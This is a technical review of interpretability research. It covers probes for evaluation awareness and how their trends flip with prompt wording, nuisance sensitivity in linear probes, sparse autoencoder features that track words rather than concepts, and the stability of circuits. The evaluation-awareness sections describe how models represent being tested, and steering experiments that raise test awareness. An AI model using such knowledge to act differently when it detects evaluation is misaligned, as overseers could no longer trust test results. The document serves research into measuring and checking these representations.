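A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness increases with size if they chose the first framing, and that it decreases if they chose the third. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and it was positive for 21 and negative for 15.

With only four models, a correlation can be extreme even when the scores differ little. In the last row, the whole negative trend comes from the smallest model, since the other three have almost the same score. Still, each wrapper's trend on these four models is fairly repeatable across scoring prompts. When Noël split those prompts into random halves, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set. This doesn't show that the trends would hold in other models.

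The result held in part for two other model families. Correlations ranged from −0.622 to +0.999 in six Qwen3 models and from −0.843 to +0.995 in four OLMo-2 models, so the wrapper's wording can still reverse the conclusion. However, most wrappers gave a positive correlation (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2).

Noël argues that the wrappers aren't unrealistically varied, because both published correlations fall within their range. This is weak support, since the range covers nearly every possible correlation. The wrapper texts are better evidence because they are ordinary descriptions that a researcher might write, such as a trial under human supervision or a chat with someone going about their day.

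Noël also calls the disagreement between the two published studies a wrapper effect, but his experiment shows only that wording could produce such a disagreement. Both studies describe a synthetic set of 203 contrasting prompts from earlier work, apparently the same set, but they tested different models. Other settings may have contributed too. Chaudhary and colleagues found that one model's score dropped substantially when they changed the chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking. In Noël's own work, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

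### How similar the directions are

The scores differ because the directions differ. Noël compared the directions using their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions built from the same wrapper on separate halves of the task texts had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wrappers had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

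The first number is weak evidence about the quality of the direction. Because the task text is the same on both sides, subtraction cancels most of its effect, and even the direction from a single task text has a cosine of 0.9925 to the full one. Adding hundreds of task texts makes the estimate more precise but no less dependent on the wrapper. This doesn't apply to every contrast set. In Manek's released set, where the wording varies between pairs, a direction from one pair had a cosine of only 0.138 to the full direction.

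Two random directions in such a large space would give a number of roughly zero. The second number is still well above that, so the directions from different wrappers have something in common. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all wrappers, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing and 31% to the framing of ordinary use. The common part might represent evaluation or vocabulary that many of the framings share, such as words for watching and grading.

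Truth directions also depend on the prompt, although not every change of wording matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones. When they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. But directions from several differently worded instructions were very similar, so the presence of an instruction mattered much more than its wording.

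An instruction to judge a statement may also change how the model processes the statement's truth, so the change in direction isn't necessarily a fault in the probe. It still means that a truth direction found without an instruction may not work on prompts that have one.

Poulis and colleagues found a clearer mistake in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on statements like the one about Paris separated true from false almost perfectly, but it reversed the labels on nearly all negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both positive and negated statements, so testing only positive ones would have hidden the difference between the layers.

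### When the scoring set is too easy

The 400 prompts used to score evaluation awareness have the same weakness that Devbunova found. The test prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, and the others are real user requests. Noël trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test prompt, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated a user request.

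The classifier learned from labels for these prompts and the probe didn't, so the comparison between them isn't fair. The result does show that a high score isn't enough to tell whether a direction represents evaluation or exam format. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) makes a more informative comparison. It uses a probe to predict whether a model will follow the user or the system prompt when they conflict, and compares the probe's accuracy of 0.97 with that of a baseline built from surface features. The probe beats the baseline by 17 points, much less than its 47-point margin over chance.

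Noël adapted control tasks to this kind of probe. A direction made by subtraction isn't trained on the scoring set, so it can't memorise those labels, but the contrast itself can be scrambled. For each contrasting pair, Noël flipped a coin to decide which activation to subtract from which:

scrambled direction = average of s × (activation on one prompt − activation on the other), where s is 1 or −1 at random

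A direction built this way has no consistent meaning, yet across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats it reached 70% to 116% of the scores Manek published. Scores this high are possible because the two groups of prompts differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction separates them a little. Choosing the best layer and ignoring the sign also raises the score. With one prompt format, only one of the four models had a score two standard deviations above those of the scrambled directions. With the other format, two of the other three models did.

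Heidari and colleagues also compared their direction with random ones and concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness. The comparison rules out a general tendency of the activations to separate the groups, but the direction could still reflect some other difference between user requests and benchmark prompts, such as format.

### Which published results survived

Noël could reanalyse both published studies because their authors had released their data. The table shows the main results.

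| Published claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues: evaluation awareness increases with model size | subtract the score expected from choosing the best layer | correlation falls from 0.600 to 0.561 |
| Manek: the layer with the best AUROC shifts as models grow | resample the scoring prompts | best layer moves across 26% of the layers in the median model and 83% in the worst |
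| Manek: Qwen2.5-7B has a score of 0.190 | compare with scrambled directions | scrambled directions score 0.203 or 0.220 |

The first claim passed only a mild check. Noël didn't run the scrambled-direction test on all 15 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, or rebuild their directions with other wrappers. The correction removes one artificial source of high scores but doesn't address the effect of wording.

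Noël calls the second claim "not identified", meaning that the data can't settle it. The AUROC is nearly the same at many layers, so a small change in the prompts can move the peak a long way. The case against the claim is incomplete, however, because Manek reports that the best layer in Qwen2.5 moves from 97% of the way through the 3B model to 2% of the way through the 14B model, a larger shift than the worst instability Noël found. Whether this shift is real depends on how stable the peak is in those two models, so reporting the range for each model would be more useful than a median.

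Chaudhary and colleagues had left Qwen models out of their main analysis because the models' scores didn't follow the trend, and cited reports that Qwen was trained on benchmark data. Noël found that the smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones with 18 of the 36 wrappers. If exposure to the benchmark were the only cause, the pattern should have appeared with nearly all of them. Wording alone could have produced the anomaly, though this doesn't rule out exposure.

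### Equal accuracy, different measurements

Even good performance on a difficult test set doesn't establish what a probe measures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why with two made-up scores. T is 1 if the target is present and 0 if it isn't, and N is defined the same way for a nuisance property. The first score is T and the second is T + 0.4N.

| Target T | Nuisance N | First score | Second score |
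|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every example with the target above every example without it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But only the second score changes when the nuisance changes and the target stays the same. Any weight on N between 0 and 1 gives the same AUROC, so you can't infer the weight even from perfect accuracy.

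Klein therefore edits the text to change only the nuisance property and measures

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score after the edit ÷ gap between the average scores of the two target classes

The change counts as positive if the score moves towards the class that the nuisance accompanied in training. Klein computes the class gap on examples where the target and nuisance are uncorrelated. The second score above changes by 0.4 and its class gap is 1, so its sensitivity is 0.4. The first score has a sensitivity of zero.

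In one experiment, the target was whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was the person's gender. Klein trained 70 linear probes of standard types on data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. In the real dataset, the figures are 85% and 91%. A language model then changed only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in new biographies. That model and a second one checked each pair of texts without being told which was the original, and both accepted 93% of the edits.

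In Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of the probes were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, with AUROCs within 0.01 of it. Yet changing the gender moved their scores by anything from 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap between surgeons and nurses. A researcher who chose among them by accuracy would have little idea which kind of probe they had. These are the ranges among equally accurate probes in all four experiments:

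| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Opinion of a product | writer's use of "I" or "we" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Opinion of a product | words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For some probes of opinions about service, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the score most of the way to the other class. Words such as "not" had little effect, so an accurate probe can also be fairly insensitive to a nuisance. To check the edits themselves, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap.

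The results for product reviews help explain this sensitivity. Negative reviews naturally contain more words such as "not", but people use "I" and "we" about equally often in positive and negative reviews. When Klein made both properties equally good predictors in the training data, the probes relied on "I" and "we" at least as much as on words such as "not". A chance imbalance in the training prompts can therefore be enough for a probe to pick up a property that has no natural connection to the target.

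### Decorrelated training and nuisance erasure

The most direct remedy is to balance the training data. Klein selected examples so that half of the surgeons and half of the nurses were men. The most accurate probes then had an average sensitivity to gender between −0.08 and 0.08. As with Devbunova's second probe, using the nuisance variable does little to reduce the training loss once that variable no longer predicts the label.

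Balancing worked less well for restaurant reviews, where the sensitivity of the best Qwen probes still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Good food and good service have similar directions in the model's activations, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe for one tends to respond to the other. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancelled out in the average. For the median probe, the average change was only 0.07, although individual edits moved the score by an average of 0.25 in one direction or the other.

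If a researcher can't balance the data, they can try nuisance erasure. For gender, this means taking the difference between the average activations on texts about male and female surgeons, doing the same for nurses, and removing both directions from the activations before training the probe. With the unbalanced data, erasure reduced a standard probe's gender sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Because some sensitivity remained, a researcher should still test the probe with edited texts.

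Choosing between probes using examples that break the correlation, in this case male nurses and female surgeons, also helps. Choosing the standard probe with the best AUROC on these examples reduced the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13. When Klein included probes with erasure among the options, the sensitivity fell to 0.03. Neither choice reduced the ordinary AUROC by more than 0.002. The examples can't validate a probe, though, because one that reversed the gender stereotype would also get a perfect score on them.

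All three remedies require the researcher to name the nuisance property first. A probe that passes the check for gender may still depend on the length of the biography or the person's nationality.

### What a faulty probe leaves open

Devbunova, Noël and Klein all draw conclusions only about the measurement method. A probe that detects exam format doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of being tested. In the "Banana" experiment, the unsupervised probes missed sentiment even though the activations still grouped the reviews by it, less prominently than by the inserted word.

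A clean probe wouldn't settle the question either, because a model can represent a concept without using it. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, the probe's scores barely predicted which responses mentioned being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and often no better than for a random direction. But subtracting the direction from a model's activations, which pushes them towards the evaluator side, increased the awareness of a test expressed in responses by up to about 0.7 points in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence behaviour, but it came from one pair of phrases, so the experiment doesn't separate the concept's effect from the wording's. Repeating it with directions from several wrappers would show how much of the effect depends on those phrases.

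## Checking whether a feature tracks a concept or a word

To build a probe, researchers start with a concept and look for a direction that matches it. With a sparse autoencoder, they train it first and label its features afterward, usually by running the model on a large body of text, collecting the passages that activate a feature most, and describing what those passages have in common.

Passages that share a concept usually share words too. If a feature's top passages all show someone giving up on a plan and trying another, many of them will probably contain "wait". Labelling the feature "backtracking" assumes that "wait" is incidental and that the feature would respond to the same idea in other words. But the passages fit the label "the word 'wait'" just as well. The "cryptographic keys" feature from the indirect-object task had the same ambiguity.

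To find out which label is right, a researcher needs texts that contain the word or the concept but not both. Two of the examples below come from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| | Someone backtracks | Nobody backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "wait" | "Wait, that's wrong. I'll start again." | "Please wait by the entrance" |
| No "wait" | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | "The entrance is on the left" |

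A feature for backtracking should be active on both texts in the left column, and a feature for the word should be active on both texts in the top row. The passages that activate the feature most strongly mostly resemble the top-left cell, where both labels predict activation, so they can't show which label is right. One test therefore inserts the suspect words into text without the concept, and another expresses the concept without the words.

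### One neuron, several meanings

The problem predates sparse autoencoders. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) listed the ten sentences that most activated each neuron it studied in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a set of novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

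Annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of randomly drawn groups of sentences. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets. Random directions in the activation space also had a pattern 82% of the time, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron stands for anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster differs between datasets. Some directions did have a stable meaning. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs in a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce.

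Sparse autoencoder features may be more consistent than neurons, since researchers designed the method to find directions with a single meaning. But researchers still label both from the passages that activate them most, so comparing those passages across several datasets is an easy first check.

### Inserting the words without the concept

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied both tests to features that seemed to represent reasoning. They chose candidates by contrast, as earlier studies had done. They ran a model on 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*:

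d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) ÷ standard deviation within the two groups

The top 100 features became the candidates. This selection has the same weakness as building a probe by subtraction, because the two kinds of text differ in vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning. The selection also depended heavily on the choice of reasoning text. In the Gemma 3 models, the top-100 lists from two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 features.

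For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting short phrases. They classified each feature by the largest effect, this time using Cohen's *d* to compare ordinary text with and without the insertion. The table gives the range over 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

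| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's *d* | Share of the 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 10–55% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least slightly to tokens alone. The average effect ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 across combinations. Two older Gemma 2 models were less sensitive, with 43–56% of candidates responding and at most 8% showing a large effect.

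Choosing the best of eight methods can't explain these results, because with 500 passages per condition even an effect of 0.2 is about three standard errors. A more serious problem is that the experiment compared the altered passages with unaltered text. Inserting random words in the same places would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the passage.

A feature that responds to inserted tokens may still respond more strongly to real reasoning text. Ma and colleagues report activations for one combination, in which 45% of features responded. The average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the tokens seem to account for 94% of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, and by that measure the tokens account for only 36%. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the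 average. The range of 45–90% therefore counts features that respond to the tokens, but the tokens may explain only part of how many of those features respond to reasoning text.

#### A search for counterexamples

Some features barely responded to the tokens, and Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these in each combination with the help of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. The procedure was as follows:

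1. Gemini received the feature's top tokens and passages and proposed what the feature detects.
2. It wrote five passages that fitted this description but contained no reasoning. A passage counted as a false positive if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning passage.
3. It paraphrased five of the feature's top reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
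4. It repeated the process up to ten times, stopping once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

None of the 248 features was confirmed as a reasoning feature, nor were any of 117 more in three other models. One feature was active on "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" but inactive on a paraphrased arithmetic problem about sharing bananas that didn't contain "I need to". Gemini's conclusion was that the feature detects a person announcing their next steps.

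This is good evidence against the label "reasoning", but it doesn't show that the feature tracks only a word. Announcing a plan in the first person is a concept too, and working out which tyre is low arguably involves reasoning. Some paraphrases removed the deliberation along with the wording, leaving only a plain statement of the answer.

The search was also designed to find failures, so three counterexamples of each kind show that a feature is imperfect, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. Running the same search on a feature whose meaning nobody disputes, or on a probe trained to detect reasoning, would show whether anything could pass this test.

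*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected features for five personality traits using 500 contrasting pairs of texts per trait. The features still met the selection criteria after a language model paraphrased all the pairs. The conscientiousness feature was active on 349 texts with the trait and 20 without it, while the openness feature met the criteria more narrowly, with 208 and 113. Paraphrases can keep words that signal the trait, so this is a weaker test than deliberately removing those words.

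### Expressing the concept without the words

The best evidence that models can represent a concept without its usual words comes from studies of emotion. Most studies of emotion in language models use sentences such as "I was devastated", so they can't show whether a feature responds to grief or to the word "devastated". For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion only through the situation. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photo and an urn. The scenes cover eight emotions in three topics each, and 96 neutral scenes cover the same topics.

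Linear probes separated the emotional scenes from the neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models, reaching an AUROC of at least 0.999 within the first 9–38% of the layers. The probes gave 24 detailed but unemotional scenes an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes, so they weren't just detecting vivid writing. Emotion words alone can't explain this separation.

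Identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder. The table gives the AUROC for this task. For the last column, Keeman trained the probe on texts with emotion words and tested it on scenes without them.

| Model | Trained and tested with emotion words | Trained and tested without | Trained with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
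| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |

The paper emphasises the small drop of 1–7% from the first column of scores to the second, which shows that the models' activations contain the emotion even when the text has no emotion words. The last column tests earlier studies more directly, because it shows whether a direction found with emotion words still works without them. It mostly does in the larger models, but the loss is 6–19 points. Some of this loss comes from other differences between the two sets of texts, since probes trained without emotion words also lost accuracy on texts with them, scoring 0.92–0.96.

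The smallest models also seem to process the emotion differently when the text contains no emotion words. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, disabling the attention heads in a single layer reduced accuracy by more than 20% for only one of the 16 layers when the text contained emotion words, but for 12 layers when it didn't. In the 8B and 9B models, at most one layer had an effect this large with either kind of text.

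Keeman also patched activations from texts with emotion words into scenes without them, and concluded that the patches carry a general signal that something emotional is happening rather than a specific emotion. The evidence for this is unclear. The paper counts a patch as successful if it moves the answer towards the source text's emotion, and reports 100% success when the two texts had different emotions. By that definition, the patches did carry a specific emotion. Keeman's conclusion is supported only if success meant correctly naming the scene's emotion.

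#### What else the scenes contain

Removing emotion words still leaves words like "urn", which points to grief almost as clearly as "devastated" does. In the main probe experiments, texts about the same emotion and topic could appear in both the training and test data, so a probe might have learned words associated with bereavement instead of the concept of grief. Training on two topics and testing on the third would address this.

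Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides better material for such tests. It has 192 scenes without emotion words, each matched with a neutral version that keeps the characters, setting and approximate length. In one scene a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, and in the neutral version the fund has grown by 4%. The dataset covers six topics instead of three and also includes 48 milder scenes and 48 vivid descriptions without emotion.

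To check the scenes, Keeman ran an existing emotion classifier on them. It gave the emotional scenes an average 0.439 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.236 for the neutral versions. It identified the right emotion for only 5.2% of the emotional scenes, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. That is below the 14.3% expected from guessing, because the classifier labelled most of the scenes as disgust. Its seven categories also don't exactly match the eight emotions, which may lower the score further.

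A sentiment dictionary could still be used to separate the emotional scenes from the neutral ones, partly because of words such as "death" and "died". The battery therefore rules out emotion words as the explanation, but not words that describe the situation. A classifier trained on word counts, like the one Noël used for evaluation awareness, would show how well vocabulary alone separates the scenes.

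*AIPsy-Affect* reports no new results about models' activations, and *Whether, Not Which* used probes rather than sparse autoencoder features. Together they show that a model can represent something close to an emotion when the word for it is absent from the text, but not that any feature labelled with an emotion does so. An obvious next use for the scenes is to test the emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. According to *AIPsy-Affect*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues caution that their probes may favour explicit expressions of emotion.

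### When the autoencoder is at fault

A feature can also fail the test even though the model represents the concept. *Beyond Token Scale* compares ordinary features, learned from single tokens, with features learned from activations averaged over a stretch of text. After the researchers removed the usual verbal cues, the ordinary features detected less than 5% of the cases of backtracking, while the averaged ones detected 66%, so the information was still in the model's activations.

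One reason for such failures is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered while studying how models spell (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). In Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that is active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". The model could still identify the first letter of "short" because another feature, active only on forms of that word, supplied the information.

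This happens because training rewards an autoencoder for reproducing the activation with as little feature activity as possible. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles. The autoencoder can represent the word "short" in two ways:

- Separate features: both are active with strength 1, at a total cost of 2.
- Absorption: the "short" feature points halfway between the two directions and is active alone with strength √2, at a cost of about 1.41.

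A sparse autoencoder can reproduce the activation for "short" exactly by using separate "short" and "starts with S" features, or by absorption, where the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" information. The sparsity penalty favors absorption because it activates fewer features. Absorption causes no error here because "short" always begins with S, but the "starts with S" feature is then active for other S words and not for "short". In a simulation with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder learned a feature that failed to activate in the same way.

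Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by intervening on the real model. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the first letter. After they took the "starts with S" component out of that feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, more often in those with more features or fewer active at once.

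A list of top passages can't reveal absorption, because the words the feature misses never appear on it. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the concept, finding examples that the probe picks up and the feature doesn't, and using ablation to identify what represents the concept in those examples.

Ma and colleagues propose a different reason why sparsity might favour words. A cue such as "wait" may have a single direction, while the many ways of reasoning are spread over many directions. Suppose the cue has size 1, and the rest also has a total size of about 1 but is spread over 100 directions, so that each typically contributes 0.1. If the penalty for activity subtracts 0.2 from every contribution and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size. The rest keeps about 1%, because few of its contributions exceed 0.2. This explains how a feature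 could track a word rather than reasoning, but it assumes that the model has no single direction for reasoning, which is part of what the experiments are meant to test.

A hard limit on the number of active features can cause more trivial failures. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples in which a feature ranked 128th on a sentence, just inside the limit, but between 134th and 223rd on a paraphrase. The feature counts as inactive on the paraphrase even if its strength has hardly changed. Recording its value before applying the limit shows whether this has happened.

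### Could the word be how the model represents the concept?

A feature that depends on a word may still track a concept. When a model writes "Wait" in the middle of a calculation, it is often about to reconsider, and the activation at that word could encode the decision to do so. Ma and colleagues accept that words can be part of how reasoning is expressed. They also don't rule out features that combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

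Activation alone can't show whether a feature tracks the word or the decision, because either kind of feature could be active on "Wait". The difference lies in how the rest of the model uses the feature. Suppose a model has written "17 + 25 = 32. Wait, the answer is" and is about to give a number. The researcher can measure how much more probable 42 is than 32 as the model's next output, and then intervene on the feature.

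| Intervention | If the feature only marks the word | If it carries the decision to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Keep "Wait" in the text but remove the feature | 42 stays about as probable | 42 becomes less probable |
| Replace "Wait" with a neutral word and add the feature | little change | 42 becomes more probable |
| Write "That sum is off" instead of "Wait", then remove the feature | little change | 42 becomes less probable |

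The researcher must keep the text fixed while changing the feature. If the model were generating new text, a feature that only made it write "wait" more often could still lead to more corrections, because each "wait" would become part of the model's input and affect what it wrote next.

A mixed result is also possible. The feature might pass when "Wait" is present but have no effect when the text expresses doubt in other words. Other features would then drive the decision in those cases, much as the "short" feature represents the first letter for a single word while other features do so for the rest. "Backtracking" would be too broad a label for such a feature, but "reconsidering after 'wait'" would be accurate.

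The steering experiment by Ma and colleagues doesn't show whether the features track a concept or a word. They amplified each of three top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Steering strongly in almost any direction might lower accuracy like this, whatever the feature represents.

For emotion, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) comes closer, because it selects features by how much removing them changes the model's score for an emotion. About 250 features per model accounted for a substantial part of the effect. This shows that the model uses the features, but the method would also select a feature for the word "furious" if the prompts contained that word. Repeating the ablation on scenes without emotion words would show which features the model still needs when only the situation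 conveys the emotion.

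## Telling a real effect from noise and choosing how many names and wordings to use

Most of these tests compare two scores, such as a circuit's scores on two wordings or a probe's scores on two sets of prompts. The scores will almost never be identical, even if the property under test has no effect. A difference counts against an irrelevance assumption only if it is larger than noise alone would produce.

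### How much circuits vary when nothing relevant has changed

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for circuits by running EAP-IG many times on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, changing only the data. The tasks were indirect-object identification, subject-verb agreement, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt.

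They changed the data in three ways. The first was a bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset until the new one is the same size. About 37% of the original prompts are missing from the new dataset, and others appear more than once. The second used new datasets of the same kind, and the third used paraphrases. The table shows the average edge overlap between the resulting circuits. The last column includes only the five model-task combinations with results for all three changes.

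| Change to the data | Published average | Five matching combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the table, resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than rewording them does, but the three rows probably differ in more than the type of change. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs, compared with 15% for new datasets and 16% for paraphrases. Resampling alone is unlikely to make circuits that much worse, so we can't use the table to judge whether wording matters less than chance. The table does show that an overlap of 0.5 between two wordings could be ordinary noise.

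Some of the noise comes from differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With EAP's faster gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation of a connection's score equals its mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is enough to identify the strong connections, but those with scores near the search's cutoff will be included in the circuit for some samples of prompts and not others.

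The search settings also affect which connections end up in a circuit. On the year task, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. One threshold won't suit every circuit, because overlap depends heavily on size. Some of their circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model had only six connections. If two such circuits share five connections, their overlap is 5/7, or 0.71, so a single differing connection in each is enough to put them below the threshold.

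A better search method can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the original one and, at each step, measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the activation's total change. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead weights the sensitivity at each step by how much the activation changed during that step.

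Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, when the sensitivity is 2, and by 0.1 in the second, when the sensitivity is 0. CEAP gives it a score of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, which is its actual contribution. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average sensitivity, which gives 1 × (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.

To compare CEAP with EAP-IG, Wu and colleagues drew four separate samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and found a circuit from each, keeping the templates apart. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's did, or more. The circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP didn't gain stability by choosing irrelevant connections.

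### Different circuits for the same task

Even a perfectly precise search might have more than one right answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that penalises connections already used in an earlier circuit. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt.

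Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so this overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though the paper describes it as close to chance. The researchers also ran the search 20 times and found 11 connections common to all the circuits, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Twenty random circuits of this size would have no connections in common. Those 11 connections alone still produced the right name on more than 90% of prompts, so the circuits may have a small common core.

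It is also unclear whether the intact model uses all these circuits. With the first circuit switched off, the model still has 93% of the second, yet it chooses the right name only 46% of the time. Either the few connections the two circuits share are vital to the second, or connections outside both circuits disrupt it. If those outside connections disrupt it, the second circuit works only because the search has switched off the rest of the model.

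The smallest circuit in the paper raises the same doubt. Its three connections run from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, and it is right on 86.7% of prompts. In Wang and colleagues' published circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the score of the names it attends to. The three-connection circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the text. That would lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than the score of "Mary". The circuit would then give the right answer without the heads that normally detect the repetition.

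The paper gives strong evidence that different circuits can pass the same test, but weaker evidence that the model normally runs all of them. Either way, if two templates yield circuits with little in common, the model may still process both templates the same way, because two searches on one template could differ just as much.

A more demanding objective can make the circuits from different runs more similar. The paper also tested edge pruning, which learns which connections to keep. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.06 when the circuit only had to do the task, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's full distribution over next words.

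### Comparing variation between templates with variation within one

This leads to a simple rule. To find out whether a template changes the circuit, compare the variation between templates with the variation within one template:

effect of the template = average overlap within templates − average overlap between templates

For two templates, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the prompts for each template into ten batches of equal size, with no prompt in two batches.
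2. Find one circuit per batch, using the same method, circuit size and number of prompts. If the search has a random starting point, use a new one each time.
3. Compute the overlap for all 190 pairs of circuits. Of these, 90 pairs come from the same template and 100 from different templates.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.
5. Shuffle the template labels among the 20 circuits and compute the difference again. Repeat this a few thousand times.

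If only 1% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. An ordinary significance test on the 190 overlaps would be wrong, because each circuit appears in 19 of them, so one odd circuit would affect all 19. Shuffling whole circuits avoids this problem.

The same rule works for names, objects and probe directions. But the variation within a template has to include every source of noise that also affects the comparison between templates. If each template has only one circuit, the variation within a template can't be measured, so there is no baseline for the differences between templates.

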